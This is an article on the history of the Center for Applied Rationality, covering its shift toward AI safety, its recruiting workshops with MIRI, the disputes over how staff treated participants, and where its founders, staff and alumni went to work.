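# From the Center for Applied Rationality to AI safety: where its staff and alumni went

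## What CFAR is and how it came to focus on AI safety

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs residential workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Andrew Critch and Michael "Valentine" Smith founded it in 2012 as a spin-off of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that works on AI safety, meaning work intended to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Many people who taught at or attended CFAR's workshops later worked in AI safety, and CFAR (2025) claims a significant role in forming the AI safety community. Showing that a workshop led someone to a job in AI safety requires evidence of that link, as well as evidence that the person attended and later took the job.

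CFAR grew out of the rationality community, a loose movement around the website LessWrong, where MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a long series of essays on bias and belief. Yudkowsky suggested the project to Salamon, who had worked on AI risk since 2008. By her estimate, perhaps twenty people then worked in the field, doing the equivalent of about five full-time jobs. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, she recalled wanting a community in which people who worked on AI risk would feel less cut off from everyone around them. Galef and Smith joined to build a "cause-neutral" organization, one that would teach people to think better and let them choose what to think about. The founding vision thus combined teaching rationality to anyone who wanted it with helping the small group worried about AI. For four years CFAR's public position was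 cause-neutrality.

Three other organizations appear often in the careers of CFAR's staff and alumni. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, to study how AI systems can serve human preferences. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that supports university researchers working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of AI safety work.

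### What happens at a workshop

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, lasts four and a half days, from Wednesday evening to Sunday night or Monday morning. About twenty-five participants take classes together, and most stay in one large house with the staff and volunteers, usually in shared rooms. They spend much of the class time on exercises in pairs and apply the techniques to problems from their own lives. Conversations continue through meals and into the evening. The classic techniques include trigger-action plans (deciding in advance to do a certain thing when a certain event happens), the "inner simulator" (consulting one's gut expectation of how a plan will turn out) and Hamming questions (asking what the most important problem in one's life or field is and why one is not working on it). Salamon considers it one of the workshops' strengths that participants became able, at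 least briefly, to reconsider things they had taken for granted, including career paths.

CFAR ran about sixty retreats of various kinds from 2012 to 2020, each lasting four days or more, at a standard price of $3,900, according to its post *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (September 2025). Salamon counts about 1,900 attendances at such programs. The number of individuals is lower because some people came more than once.

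Goal factoring and double crux recur in what alumni write about their choices. In goal factoring, a person lists every goal served by an action she is taking or considering, including the unflattering ones, and asks whether something else would serve each goal better or more easily. If other actions cover the whole list, she can drop the original plan. If one goal remains uncovered, she has learned that it is her real reason for the plan. Salamon publicly applied the method to the decision to attend a workshop: someone who wants to support the rationality movement might start a local meetup instead, someone who wants a break might organize a camping trip, and someone who wants to get more done might write weekly reviews.

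Double crux is a procedure for two people who disagree. A crux for a person's belief is another claim that would lead her to change the belief if she changed her mind about the claim. The pair look for a claim that is a crux for both of them and on which they disagree, then investigate it instead of the original disagreement.

Suppose a programmer is thinking of starting a doctorate in machine learning. She factors the plan and finds that she wants research skill, her parents' approval and a way into AI safety. A year as a research assistant would give her the skill, and the approval matters less to her than she had assumed, so her decision now depends on whether safety organizations require the degree. A friend tells her to skip it. He would change his mind if those organizations seldom hired people without doctorates, and she would change hers if they often did. How often they hire such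 people is therefore a double crux, which the two can settle by looking at whom the organizations have hired.

Neither procedure mentions AI. The conclusions a person reaches depend on the goals she lists and the people she argues with, and at a CFAR workshop she might well have argued with an instructor who saw AI risk as an emergency.

### The announcement of December 2016

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, published on 3 December, Salamon (2016) announced that CFAR would focus on the small number of people tackling existential risk, and on AI safety in particular. She argued, in line with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that general AI would be an enormously big deal if anyone built it. CFAR had looked for a highly competent group that already had the problem under control and had found none. Salamon thought the field was held back more by the quality of its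 collective thinking than by a shortage of people who endorsed AI safety. Making AI safe is a research problem, and nobody yet held opinions that would solve it if others copied them, so she thought that winning converts would do little good but that better reasoning among the few people working on it might do a great deal.

The people she had in mind were graduate students, researchers and project managers in machine learning who cared about the risk; effective altruists, who try to direct their careers and donations to wherever they will do the most good; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how thinking succeeds in a domain as confusing as AI safety. She guessed that these were the people who could raise humanity's odds of survival most per dollar of CFAR's effort. She called the approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score for probabilistic forecasts, to set it against the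 "signal boosting" of people who spread their own opinions. (Jonah Sinick objected in the comments that good forecasters have low Brier scores, so boosting them is a step in the wrong direction.)

On this account, CFAR did not aim to persuade anyone that AI is dangerous, but choosing students by how much they might affect AI safety is a kind of recruiting, whatever the program teaches them.

Several people who shared Salamon's concern about AI thought the change was a mistake even by its own aims, because a neutral CFAR could attract participants whom an explicit AI focus would put off. One such participant commented on CFAR's announcement. They had enjoyed a workshop that May and had been willing to go partly because CFAR was, or at least pretended to be, separate from MIRI, although the two shared staff and office space. The commenter was sceptical of MIRI's work and uneasy about being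 associated with AI safety, which they said had "a huge image problem".

A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 trial camps went further, arguing that if CFAR's staff believe AI risk is the most important cause, and work and socialize almost entirely with people who agree, they will be tempted to discover and promote methods of reasoning that support that conclusion. The lawyer added that work on AI risk gets almost no feedback. People who campaign against nuclear proliferation can count the warheads they have secured, but no layperson can check whether a rationality class has made AI any safer. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers, but thought that going from half of its effort to all of it would lose more in undiscovered techniques than it gained. Another commenter answered that partial commitment also has a drawback, since people plan together more easily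 when each knows that all the others are dedicated to AI safety.

One commenter proposed that CFAR keep teaching general rationality while a new organization worked on reasoning about AI, as Open Philanthropy had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell without replacing it. Salamon guessed that there was too little money and too few capable staff for a good general rationality organization to replace CFAR. She pointed to Convergence, a small project that Galef was about to launch under CFAR, which would run double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia and would take no position on AI. By 14 December CFAR's website listed Galef under that project, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Salamon added that the ordinary workshops would also continue, with roughly as much development work as before, because CFAR valued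 an independent rationality community and still needed the fees.

On 12 December, Salamon explained in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* how neutral CFAR would remain. Staff would give participants all the information they would want from their own standpoint, even if CFAR thought some of it was misleading. They would introduce participants to skilled thinkers of any persuasion and avoid anything that would work less well if participants understood the reasoning behind it. They would not give every use of rationality equal emphasis, because CFAR was too small. Salamon also admitted that she had "goofed this up" with Galef and Smith, who had joined expecting a cause-neutral organization. She attributed such lapses to poor planning rather than deviousness.

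CFAR had posted a formal mission statement two days earlier. *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* (Salamon, 2016) drew complaints about its jargon and two requests for evidence. One reader asked how CFAR's earlier AI workshops, including one for machine-learning researchers, had turned out. Another asked whether the people CFAR trained were in an unusually good position to help the world, compared with equally intelligent people elsewhere in rich countries. Nobody in the thread answered either question. By 2019 CFAR described its aim as spreading particular norms of reasoning among particular people, but this still didn't explain how it knew it had the right people.

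The announcement probably changed how CFAR described itself more than what it did. CFAR had already run the workshop for machine-learning researchers and, with MIRI in 2015, the first summer program for prospective alignment researchers. Salamon wrote in 2025 that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other safety efforts, or because they otherwise expected it to help. At workshops, she wrote, she paid most attention to guests who might do good AI safety work, meaning those with mathematical or programming ability and a style of thinking like MIRI's, and to guests likely to donate or spread the community's culture. She was "scared about AI risk, all the time", and too tired to take much interest in guests with other skills. She thinks this also made the alumni community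 narrower over time, which is close to what the lawyer had predicted.

Salamon's account calls for some caution because she wrote it nine years later, in a post that asked for money on the grounds that CFAR had broken with its past. But most of it reflects badly on her, and other people knew enough to dispute the part about donors.

### The pause and the relaunch

The pandemic stopped CFAR's residential workshops in early 2020, and its staff began a sabbatical, part of which they had already planned. The break lasted far longer than the pandemic required because Salamon had come to doubt the enterprise. She worried that common strategies for getting many people to "sync up" their beliefs were useless in predictable ways, and that she had done too much of this in her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI. CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022 but was otherwise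 quiet until 2025, when its team tested a new program at Arbor Summer Camp and warned participants not to expect a polished experience. CFAR held its first mainline workshop in three years in November 2025, and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

About two-thirds of the workshop material comes from the old curriculum. All the instructors now work very part-time, and fees run from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. The purpose of the workshops has changed more. Salamon wrote that CFAR no longer works backwards from any goal such as recruiting people to AI safety or improving AI policy, though she called the relation of her own motives to AI safety "complicated". She no longer wants anyone to attend, donate or join the staff on the promise that it will somehow help with AI risk. She thinks guests who practise deferring to instructors about what to do with their own minds, for the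 sake of a distant payoff they cannot check, may later find it easier to defer to a cult leader.

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, who left in 2019, did not believe in the reform and warned his friends and family against the new workshops. He wrote that some staff members had pursued agendas, often without saying so, that could take priority over a participant's interests, though he thought that at least 95 percent of participants had not encountered this problem. He declined to give details. Salamon disputed the charge. She replied that she had generally told participants when AI safety recruiting affected her dealings with them, and that the mistakes she regretted concerned how groups form their beliefs, not her duties to individuals.

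The new policy also gives up the main reason donors used to have for supporting CFAR. In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000 available, enough for roughly four months, and its November workshop had lost some $28,400. Salamon said she would rather close CFAR than go back to the old appeal to donors. She expected to hold about four mainline workshops in 2026. In June 2026 Kingsley and pregreene announced one in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, to be held from 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. They hoped it would feel like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists", and CFAR's notice did not mention AI.

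## The recruiting workshops CFAR ran with MIRI

CFAR ran two programs with MIRI for people who might do technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) ran every summer from 2015 to 2019 and trained people who already wanted to do such research. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS), which began in February 2018, were shorter and more frequent and also admitted people who had barely thought about AI safety. MIRI used the workshops to help decide whom to hire.

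### The summer program

The first MSFP was a last-minute idea. It required three weeks away from work or study, and one reader of the announcement pointed out that most people would already have summer plans. An organizer agreed but said that CFAR could not have planned such a program a year earlier, when AI risk was still too far outside respectable opinion. Fewer mathematicians would have been interested then, the organizer said, and running a program for MIRI would have fitted less well with CFAR's appeal to a wide audience. CFAR was still officially cause-neutral at the time.

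By 2019 the program had shrunk to two weeks at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. According to CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019), participants got an overview of CFAR's rationality material, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research on open questions alongside MIRI staff. Food and lodging were free. The program aimed to help people better understand their own biases, notice gaps in their explanations, learn the main disagreements in the field and improve at original research.

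In its August newsletter, CFAR (2019) reported that 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers attended that summer's program. They practised double crux, wrote blog posts to develop their research ideas, and heard about the research plans of two visitors, alignment researcher Paul Christiano and CFAR co-founder Andrew Critch. The program had more mathematics than AIRCS and was aimed more at people interested in "embedded agency", MIRI's name for the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

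### How AIRCS worked

CFAR had tried something similar in September 2016 with "CFAR for ML", a single workshop for machine-learning researchers. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for it. The workshop included most of a mainline workshop, followed by a day of discussion about alignment. MIRI did not help run it, but AIRCS was a joint program from early on, with staff from both organizations. AIRCS groups were also smaller, with about 15 participants instead of 23, so that people could talk one to one.

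The organizers' figures for the length and frequency of AIRCS workshops differ. CFAR and MIRI (2019) wrote that the workshops lasted five days and took place about every two months. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the web page that invited people to apply, gives the length as four days. One participant counted four days and five nights, which probably accounts for the difference. One organizer put the frequency at about nine workshops a year, but that figure may include events for returning alumni, such as one that CFAR ran in the summer of 2019.

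Attending was free, and MIRI paid for lodging, food and travel from anywhere in the world. It drew participants largely from communities whose style of thinking seemed to suit the problem. MIRI gave the example of functional programming, a way of writing software that treats programs much like mathematical functions. Mathematicians and physicists also came, and at least one economist was invited. Some participants could cite the alignment literature from memory, while others came out of curiosity.

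Edward Kmett, who is well known among users of the functional programming language Haskell, attended about eight to ten of the workshops while collaborating with MIRI. He wanted to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked with the computer scientists and mathematicians he knew, because he worried that he would otherwise give them a wrong impression of MIRI. His involvement presumably helped a great deal in reaching functional programmers.

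About half of the curriculum covered rationality and half covered alignment. The rationality classes included double crux, the inner simulator and Focusing, a technique for putting vague feelings into words. The alignment classes covered forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lie, and research approaches other than MIRI's, including Christiano's. Classes usually lasted 70 minutes, and instructors repeated them for small groups whose membership kept changing. Later workshops gave more time to AI risk and to the biases that seem to distort discussions of it.

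A person who helped run AIRCS estimated that about a quarter of the content was Circling, a guided conversation in which people describe what they are feeling in the moment, including about one another. One workshop had two sessions in small groups and then a long one with everybody, and a participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

The same organizer believed that all or most participants had passed a technical interview before being invited, and described the workshop as part of an extended job interview. Staff and participants assessed each other, and participants absorbed some of the culture of MIRI and the rationality community. Staff judged both a person's ability and whether they fitted that culture. They then compared impressions in a staff meeting, where they sometimes ruled someone out rather quickly.

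### Hires and jobs by December 2019

In its progress report that December, CFAR (2019) wrote that MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates and was considering more. In all, 12 graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. Some had gone to OpenAI's alignment team, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research group at Oxford), or Ought (a nonprofit research lab). Three of the 12, two interns and one full-time employee, had since left and were no longer working as alignment researchers. CFAR judged that AIRCS had played "a non-trivial causal role" in 9 of the 12 cases.

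Four months earlier, in August, CFAR had counted eight alumni in new full-time safety jobs, and roughly half of them said AIRCS had played a substantial role in the move. The share that CFAR credited to the workshops rose to three-quarters in December, but by then CFAR was including internships and counting any non-trivial role. The August figure of about four people is therefore the better guide to how many owed a full-time job largely to AIRCS.

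At the reported pace, AIRCS would have had between 165 and 250 places from February 2018 to the end of 2019, or roughly 14 to 20 for each of the twelve jobs and internships. That is a small yield for a program that flew people in from around the world, but not for a field in which CFAR could count only 66 technical alignment researchers at five leading groups. CFAR also expected more alumni to take such positions, since earlier programs had often taken a couple of years to show effects.

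AIRCS took up about a third of CFAR's staff time. AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019. MIRI benefited more from this than other employers did. CFAR acknowledged this when it told donors who thought little of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. The workshops also let MIRI get to know candidates before hiring them, which CFAR hoped would improve MIRI's choices.

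### An applicant whom MIRI rejected

One unsuccessful applicant published a long account of his experience. He was a French computer scientist who had done postdoctoral research in logic and automata theory, the mathematical study of abstract computing machines. In February 2019 he saw a post by Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, urging software engineers who were effective altruists to apply. He didn't consider himself an effective altruist and was unsure what MIRI did, but he thought it sounded fun.

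He took an online programming quiz and then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the second one technical. He said he had only skimmed MIRI's work and was not convinced that AI posed a serious risk. MIRI still invited him to AIRCS and gave him a paid 14-hour programming project. Two hours of work at MIRI's rate paid more than a French doctoral student earns in a day.

The workshop became difficult for him when he had to be personal. Participants practised CFAR's techniques on a real problem from their own lives, and one of his biggest was that he needed a job. The instructor helping him might later have a say in whether he got one. In the Circling sessions, he understood that he should be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who were considering him for an internship. On the last day he had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop, which for him was a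 job interview, without knowing the result.

He also kept some of his disagreements to himself. Shlegeris gave a talk comparing the computing power of today's machines with what it would take to simulate a human brain or the whole evolution of life, and asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. The applicant thought that technology doesn't work that way, and that programs fail by default and work only when somebody has a plan and makes a precise effort. He gave a shorter objection instead, partly because the full one was hard to put into words and partly because he doubted it would help him get hired.

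He was franker in other conversations. Just after the class on double crux, he argued with a staff member about whether anyone would soon build an AI as capable as a human, and worked out that he was far more pessimistic than most of the staff about the future of scientific research. Double crux is meant to uncover differences like this. Another staff member, from MIRI, told him his questions showed he did not really understand the risks.

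During a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris that it was awkward to be at a CFAR workshop and a job interview at once. He suggested warning future applicants, and added that the workshop would be easier for him if he already had his answer. He said he wasn't asking for one, but later admitted that he had been, and that he had feared a direct request would hurt his chances. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to proceed for the time being.

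Shlegeris replied publicly, after showing the applicant his comment. He called the applicant "a really smart, good programmer" and confirmed that the workshop had made the difference. He had guessed beforehand that the applicant knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately. Inviting him was a risk, and at the workshop Shlegeris concluded that it had not worked out. Shlegeris thought he had warned the applicant about the awkwardness, and considered himself unusually open with applicants, but agreed that openness often wasn't enough. He wished he knew how to do it better.

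Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI and that the organizers hoped its graduates would go into many kinds of AI safety work. She also corrected the applicant's report that she had given participants a rule against discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked to hear about it. She said she followed something like that rule herself, with exceptions, but had not meant to impose it on anyone. The staff kept making small changes to the format in response to feedback, and she wondered whether they would eventually find a better one.

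The applicant accepted that he had misremembered some of what people said, and a speaker at the workshop corrected him on another point, so his reports of other people's words need some caution. His account of what he held back, and why, is firmer evidence because it concerns his own motives and does him little credit. He was not especially bitter. He said he had appreciated the workshop and had written the account he would have liked to read before going.

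Another commenter thought the situation had affected the applicant more than it affected most people at such events, though she or he had often felt the same strain at Bay Area gatherings where future employers might be in the room. But the applicant knew from the start that MIRI was assessing him, and this made it hard for him to speak freely.

### The dispute over recruiting at workshops

The question of whether CFAR's staff had treated participants fairly came up again in 2025, in the comments on CFAR's relaunch. Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, accused some staff of having undisclosed agendas, and his accusation was not limited to AIRCS or to AI. He had assumed that everyone at CFAR felt a duty to participants much like a doctor's duty to patients, but he came to believe that some colleagues did not. In his view, a workshop makes people vulnerable because they spend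 days in an isolated place rethinking their goals and values among instructors who clearly have higher status.

One reader urged Sabien to describe specific incidents, because nobody can answer an accusation without them. Sabien said he was being as specific as he could under constraints he wished he didn't have. His charge therefore rests mainly on his position as a former insider. It is also hard to test by asking participants, as he pointed out, because if only a few people were harmed, most of the others would truthfully say that the staff had looked after them well.

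Salamon said in her defence that she had usually been open about recruiting. Another commenter objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who conceal it, but are trusted more. Salamon agreed that disclosure does not make a person neutral. She said she had mentioned her openness because she remembered an earlier version of Sabien's comment as accusing her of concealment, and she knew that accusation was false. Sabien replied that his edits had not changed the substance of the charge.

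She admitted harming some people, mostly outside the mainline workshops. They tended to be desperate to matter to AI safety, and some felt their lives would be worthless if they stopped working at CFAR or MIRI. Her attempts to help them by talking to parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure had sometimes made things worse. She thought she had since become better at avoiding this, but recognized that others might have little reason to believe her.

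The person who had helped run AIRCS defended Salamon and gave the fullest account of how the recruiting felt to staff. Staff tried to help participants with philosophical confusions and inner conflicts while judging them as possible hires. It could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then reject them in a staff meeting. The staff knew about this tension and discussed it at the time. The organizer thought they had handled it well overall and knew of no case in which they had exploited or mistreated a participant. The organizer believed that people who had a bad experience mostly felt they had wasted their time, and invited anyone who knew otherwise to come forward.

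The organizer said that the workshops were "explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI" and that the website said so. MIRI's web page, at least in the version online since 2023, doesn't mention recruitment or jobs. It describes the aim as providing "a gathering place for discussion" and introducing some thinking tools. CFAR, writing partly for donors, had said plainly that the purpose was to recruit and train programmers. People who had a technical interview with MIRI almost certainly noticed the connection, but a programmer who had read only the invitation might not have.

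Even complete openness would not have solved the applicant's problem, because a job could depend on what people said at AIRCS. Asking people to be candid about their lives and feelings works best when nothing depends on their answers. MIRI might have avoided this conflict by telling candidates its decision before the workshop, but it wanted the workshop to inform that decision. The applicant's account suggests that the staff got less honest disagreement from job candidates than they were asking for, but nothing in it supports Sabien's more serious charge that staff used participants for hidden purposes.

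### Why AIRCS ended

In October 2021 a commenter on LessWrong guessed that CFAR was about 60 percent "a hiring ground for MIRI". Salamon answered that this had been true for the last few years, with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true. By CFAR's own figure, about half of its workshop output went to recruiting and training for technical safety research in general, not just for MIRI.

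A former staff member said that from 2015 to 2018 CFAR spent most of its effort on things other than finding people for MIRI, although it ran MSFP and "kept its eyes out" for promising guests at its ordinary workshops. By the same account, AIRCS started as a more or less independent project that sometimes got logistical help from CFAR, and grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

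Salamon said the workshops had not resumed once vaccines were available because MIRI no longer had the same reason to pay for them. MIRI had covered AIRCS's direct expenses and lent researchers to help run it because it needed to hire for particular research programs, which it had since discontinued. She considered this, more than the pandemic, the main reason AIRCS had stopped. She was still interested in running similar workshops, less closely tied to MIRI, if other groups would cover the costs or supply researchers. MIRI held its last AIRCS workshops in late 2019 and early 2020, and as of 2023 it was not actively planning more.

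## Founders, staff and alumni who went on to other organizations

AIRCS graduates mostly took jobs at existing organizations, while some people with earlier ties to CFAR started new ones. Victoria Krakovna had given little thought to AI safety when she attended a pilot workshop in 2011, so CFAR could have changed her direction. She later helped found the Future of Life Institute. Andrew Critch, by contrast, co-founded CFAR and helped run its workshops. He left and eventually started BERI.

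### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded the institute in March 2014. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) identifies four of them as CFAR alumni: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicist Max Tegmark; Meia Chita-Tegmark; and Krakovna, then a doctoral student at Harvard. The fifth was the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI safety researchers together with leading AI researchers from universities and companies. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million to distribute for safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. Even a modest part in founding the institute could therefore matter more than several of the jobs that CFAR counted for AIRCS.

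Krakovna came to the institute through the rationalist community in Boston. Before the 2011 workshop she had mostly read about rationality online. That autumn she moved to Boston for her doctorate, got back in touch with some local rationalists she had met at the workshop, and soon became heavily involved in their community. Conversations there helped persuade her to take the risk from AI more seriously. In 2013 she and several others set up a group house called Citadel, modelled on rationalist houses in California and New York. She met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited that autumn. She coordinated the institute's volunteers during its first year, met DeepMind's leaders at the Puerto Rico conference, and later joined DeepMind's safety team.

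On this account, the workshop mattered to Krakovna mainly because of the people she met there. She told CFAR that without those connections she would have been less likely to become so involved in the Boston community, and that without the community she would have been less likely to work on AI safety. She did not quantify either effect, but an effect that passes through two uncertain steps shrinks along the way. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the workshop raised her chance of joining the community from 50 to 80 percent, and joining raised her chance of a career in AI safety from 10 to 60 percent. The workshop would then have raised her overall chance of such a career from 35 to 50 percent, which shows how it could be a real cause of her career without being the main one.

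Krakovna also said that what she had practised at CFAR and in the wider community made her more willing to change course. In the fourth year of her doctorate she switched to a new project and a new adviser, which she thinks saved her at least a year. DeepMind would not have hired her as a researcher without the degree.

In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's website, Victoria Krakovna said that the rationality community had convinced her that AI safety was important, and that this led her to co-found the institute. She did not mention CFAR, but this is only weak evidence that the community influenced her more than the workshop did, because nobody had asked her about CFAR.

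Tegmark gave CFAR more credit, calling it "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". His reasons were that four of the founders were alumni and that seeing so many talented idealists had given him confidence that the plan could work. The first is only a fact about who attended. The second is encouragement, which may well have mattered to someone deciding whether to start an organization that would depend on volunteers.

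But the founders did not need CFAR to introduce them. Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had already worked together on a 2011 conference of the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research in physics and cosmology. Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013. That year all four founders who were CFAR alumni wanted to do more about existential risk, and so did Aguirre, who was not an alumnus.

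The volunteers are better evidence of CFAR's importance. Boston already had monthly LessWrong meetups in 2010, but the community became much more active after many of its members attended CFAR workshops. Jim Babcock, an alumnus who lived at Citadel, guessed that without CFAR the house would not have formed in 2013 and the community would have been far less able to support the new institute. Krakovna thought that without the rationality community the institute probably wouldn't have existed in the same form, and the January 2015 conference might not have happened. She also thought some of the founders would most likely have pursued another project on existential risk.

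CFAR collected these statements from its alumni for a document about its own impact. Taken at face value, they suggest that CFAR affected when the institute began and how it worked more than whether its founders did anything about AI. The institute soon helped CFAR in return. Its first round of AI safety grants, in July 2015, included $111,757 for a CFAR workshop, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

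All five of the Future of Life Institute's founders were on its board in early 2025, according to its *Our people* page, and Krakovna was still a member in August 2026. She works on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team. Her profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, is titled *Victoria Krakovna* and lists her current subjects as AI control and deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model hides goals its developers would reject.

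### Andrew Critch and BERI

Critch helped start CFAR while finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley. In September 2013, according to his website, he took leave from a postdoctoral position in Ohio to build up the organization. He left in 2014, moving to New York in April to work as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street Capital. He returned to Berkeley in September 2015 as a research fellow at MIRI, where he studied how agents with limited computing power reason and how programs behave when they can read one another's code. In 2017 he moved to CHAI, where he worked full-time until 2021.

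Critch did not come to AI safety through a workshop, as Krakovna may have. On his website, he attributes his choice of field to the likely size of AI's effect on civilization and to many researchers' shyness about discussing extreme risks. He praises CFAR as "the best education per-dollar I've ever seen available, anywhere", but he doesn't credit it with his move into AI safety. MIRI had spun CFAR off, so he presumably knew MIRI's concerns well before MIRI hired him.

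Critch set up the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in early 2017 because university research groups are often slow to hire people and buy things. BERI does some of that work for them, for instance by employing Stuart Russell's assistant at CHAI. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave it $403,890 for its core staff and its work with CHAI, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

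BERI also made grants, starting in September 2017 with $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. In December, Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants program. Between December 2017 and March 2018, BERI awarded CFAR $1 million: $100,000 in December, $800,000 in January towards a permanent venue, and $100,000 for the new version of LessWrong. In April, Salamon joined BERI as a volunteer to manage an initiative for the Bay Area's existential-risk community.

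One of CFAR's co-founders had started an organization that a CFAR alumnus funded generously, and within about a year it had given CFAR a million dollars. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CFAR another $260,000 in 2019. Critch designed the fund's system for allocating donations, which uses the assessments of several grant recommenders. None of this implies impropriety, and designing the system doesn't show that he favoured those grants. But these funders had ties to CFAR, so their grants are poor evidence of how an outsider would have judged it.

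In 2026 Critch's main job is running Encultured AI, a company he co-founded. Tech Policy Press' *Andrew Critch*, an older contributor biography, describes it as a small video game company focused on AI. It now does business as HealthcareAgents. CHAI's *Our People* still lists him as a part-time research scientist, and in 2022 he estimated that he worked there about one day a week. He is also BERI's volunteer president, though Sawyer Bernath took over running it in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Critch's website lists his time commitment as president as an hour a month in one place and an hour a week in another.

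### Other staff and alumni

CFAR's other former staff are harder to trace. Its staff page lists sixteen of them, eleven by name and job title alone, and gives no later employer for any. The list is also incomplete, since it omits Duncan Sabien. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by December 2019, five told CFAR that burnout was a substantial reason for leaving.

In 2025, six years after leaving CFAR, Sabien wrote on MIRI's blog to ask for ideas for advertising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. That December, MIRI advertised communications jobs and told applicants to send questions to "duncan" at a MIRI email address, almost certainly Sabien. MIRI's *Team* page did not list him in May 2026, so his title and whether he still works there are unclear.

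Salamon is president of CFAR and chairs its board, on which Divia Eden and Zvi Mowshowitz also sit. She is also one of MIRI's five directors, though CFAR has stopped recruiting for MIRI.

The table lists Salamon, Sabien and four other people who each have a documented role at a CFAR program and a documented post in AI safety or a closely related field. The last column gives dates because some of the posts are old.

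| Person | Connection to CFAR | Post elsewhere | Latest documented position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Salamon | Co-founder, president | MIRI, from 2008 | President of CFAR, director of MIRI (2026) | CFAR; MIRI |
| Duncan Sabien | Curriculum director; left in 2019 | MIRI, by 2025 | Contact for MIRI job applicants (December 2025) | MIRI |
| Benya Fallenstein | Attended in July 2013 | MIRI researcher | Research staff at MIRI (May 2026) | CFAR; MIRI |
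| Jan Kulveit | Took over CFAR's European summer program in 2019 | Future of Humanity Institute | Senior Research Scholar there (2019) | CFAR |
| Peter McIntyre | Attended, then interned, in January 2015 | Future of Humanity Institute, briefly | Director of Coaching at 80,000 Hours (January 2017) | CFAR |
| John Salvatier | Instructor | AI Impacts, before CFAR | CFAR instructor (undated staff page) | CFAR |

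Of the five MIRI researchers in CFAR's 2017 case studies, only Fallenstein still appeared on MIRI's staff page in May 2026. The others may well work on AI safety elsewhere, but some of the careers CFAR counted in 2017 may have ended since.

McIntyre's story resembles Krakovna's. He was a medical student in Australia who was already keen on effective altruism. At his workshop he met organizers of the movement's EA Global conferences, which led him to run one in Melbourne. Conversations there persuaded him to take time off from medical school, and contacts he made through the conference led to several job offers. One was from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, including careers in AI safety. He guessed that without CFAR he would more likely than not have finished his medical degree first.

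Kulveit had already helped start the Czech rationality and effective altruism community and taken up his research post in Oxford when the European Summer Program on Rationality became an independent organization under him, so he did not leave CFAR for AI safety. CFAR sent a staff member to help with the handover, but Kulveit ran the 2019 program on his own.

People also came to CFAR from other organizations. Salvatier was a software engineer at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop, before he taught at CFAR. Timothy Telleen-Lawton spent four years at GiveWell before becoming CFAR's executive director in February 2018. A count of people who have worked at both CFAR and an AI safety organization will therefore include some, like Salvatier, who can't have entered the field because of their work at CFAR.

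Julia Galef stepped down as CFAR's president at the end of 2016 to work on the Update Project, formerly called Convergence, which was only loosely connected with AI. It aimed to help decision-makers form more accurate views, especially about how to do a great deal of good, and Open Philanthropy partly funded it. She later turned to writing and published *The Scout Mindset* in 2021. Eli Tyre's documented work at CFAR was also about reasoning in general. He looked for ways to resolve deep disagreements and co-led a training program for instructors.

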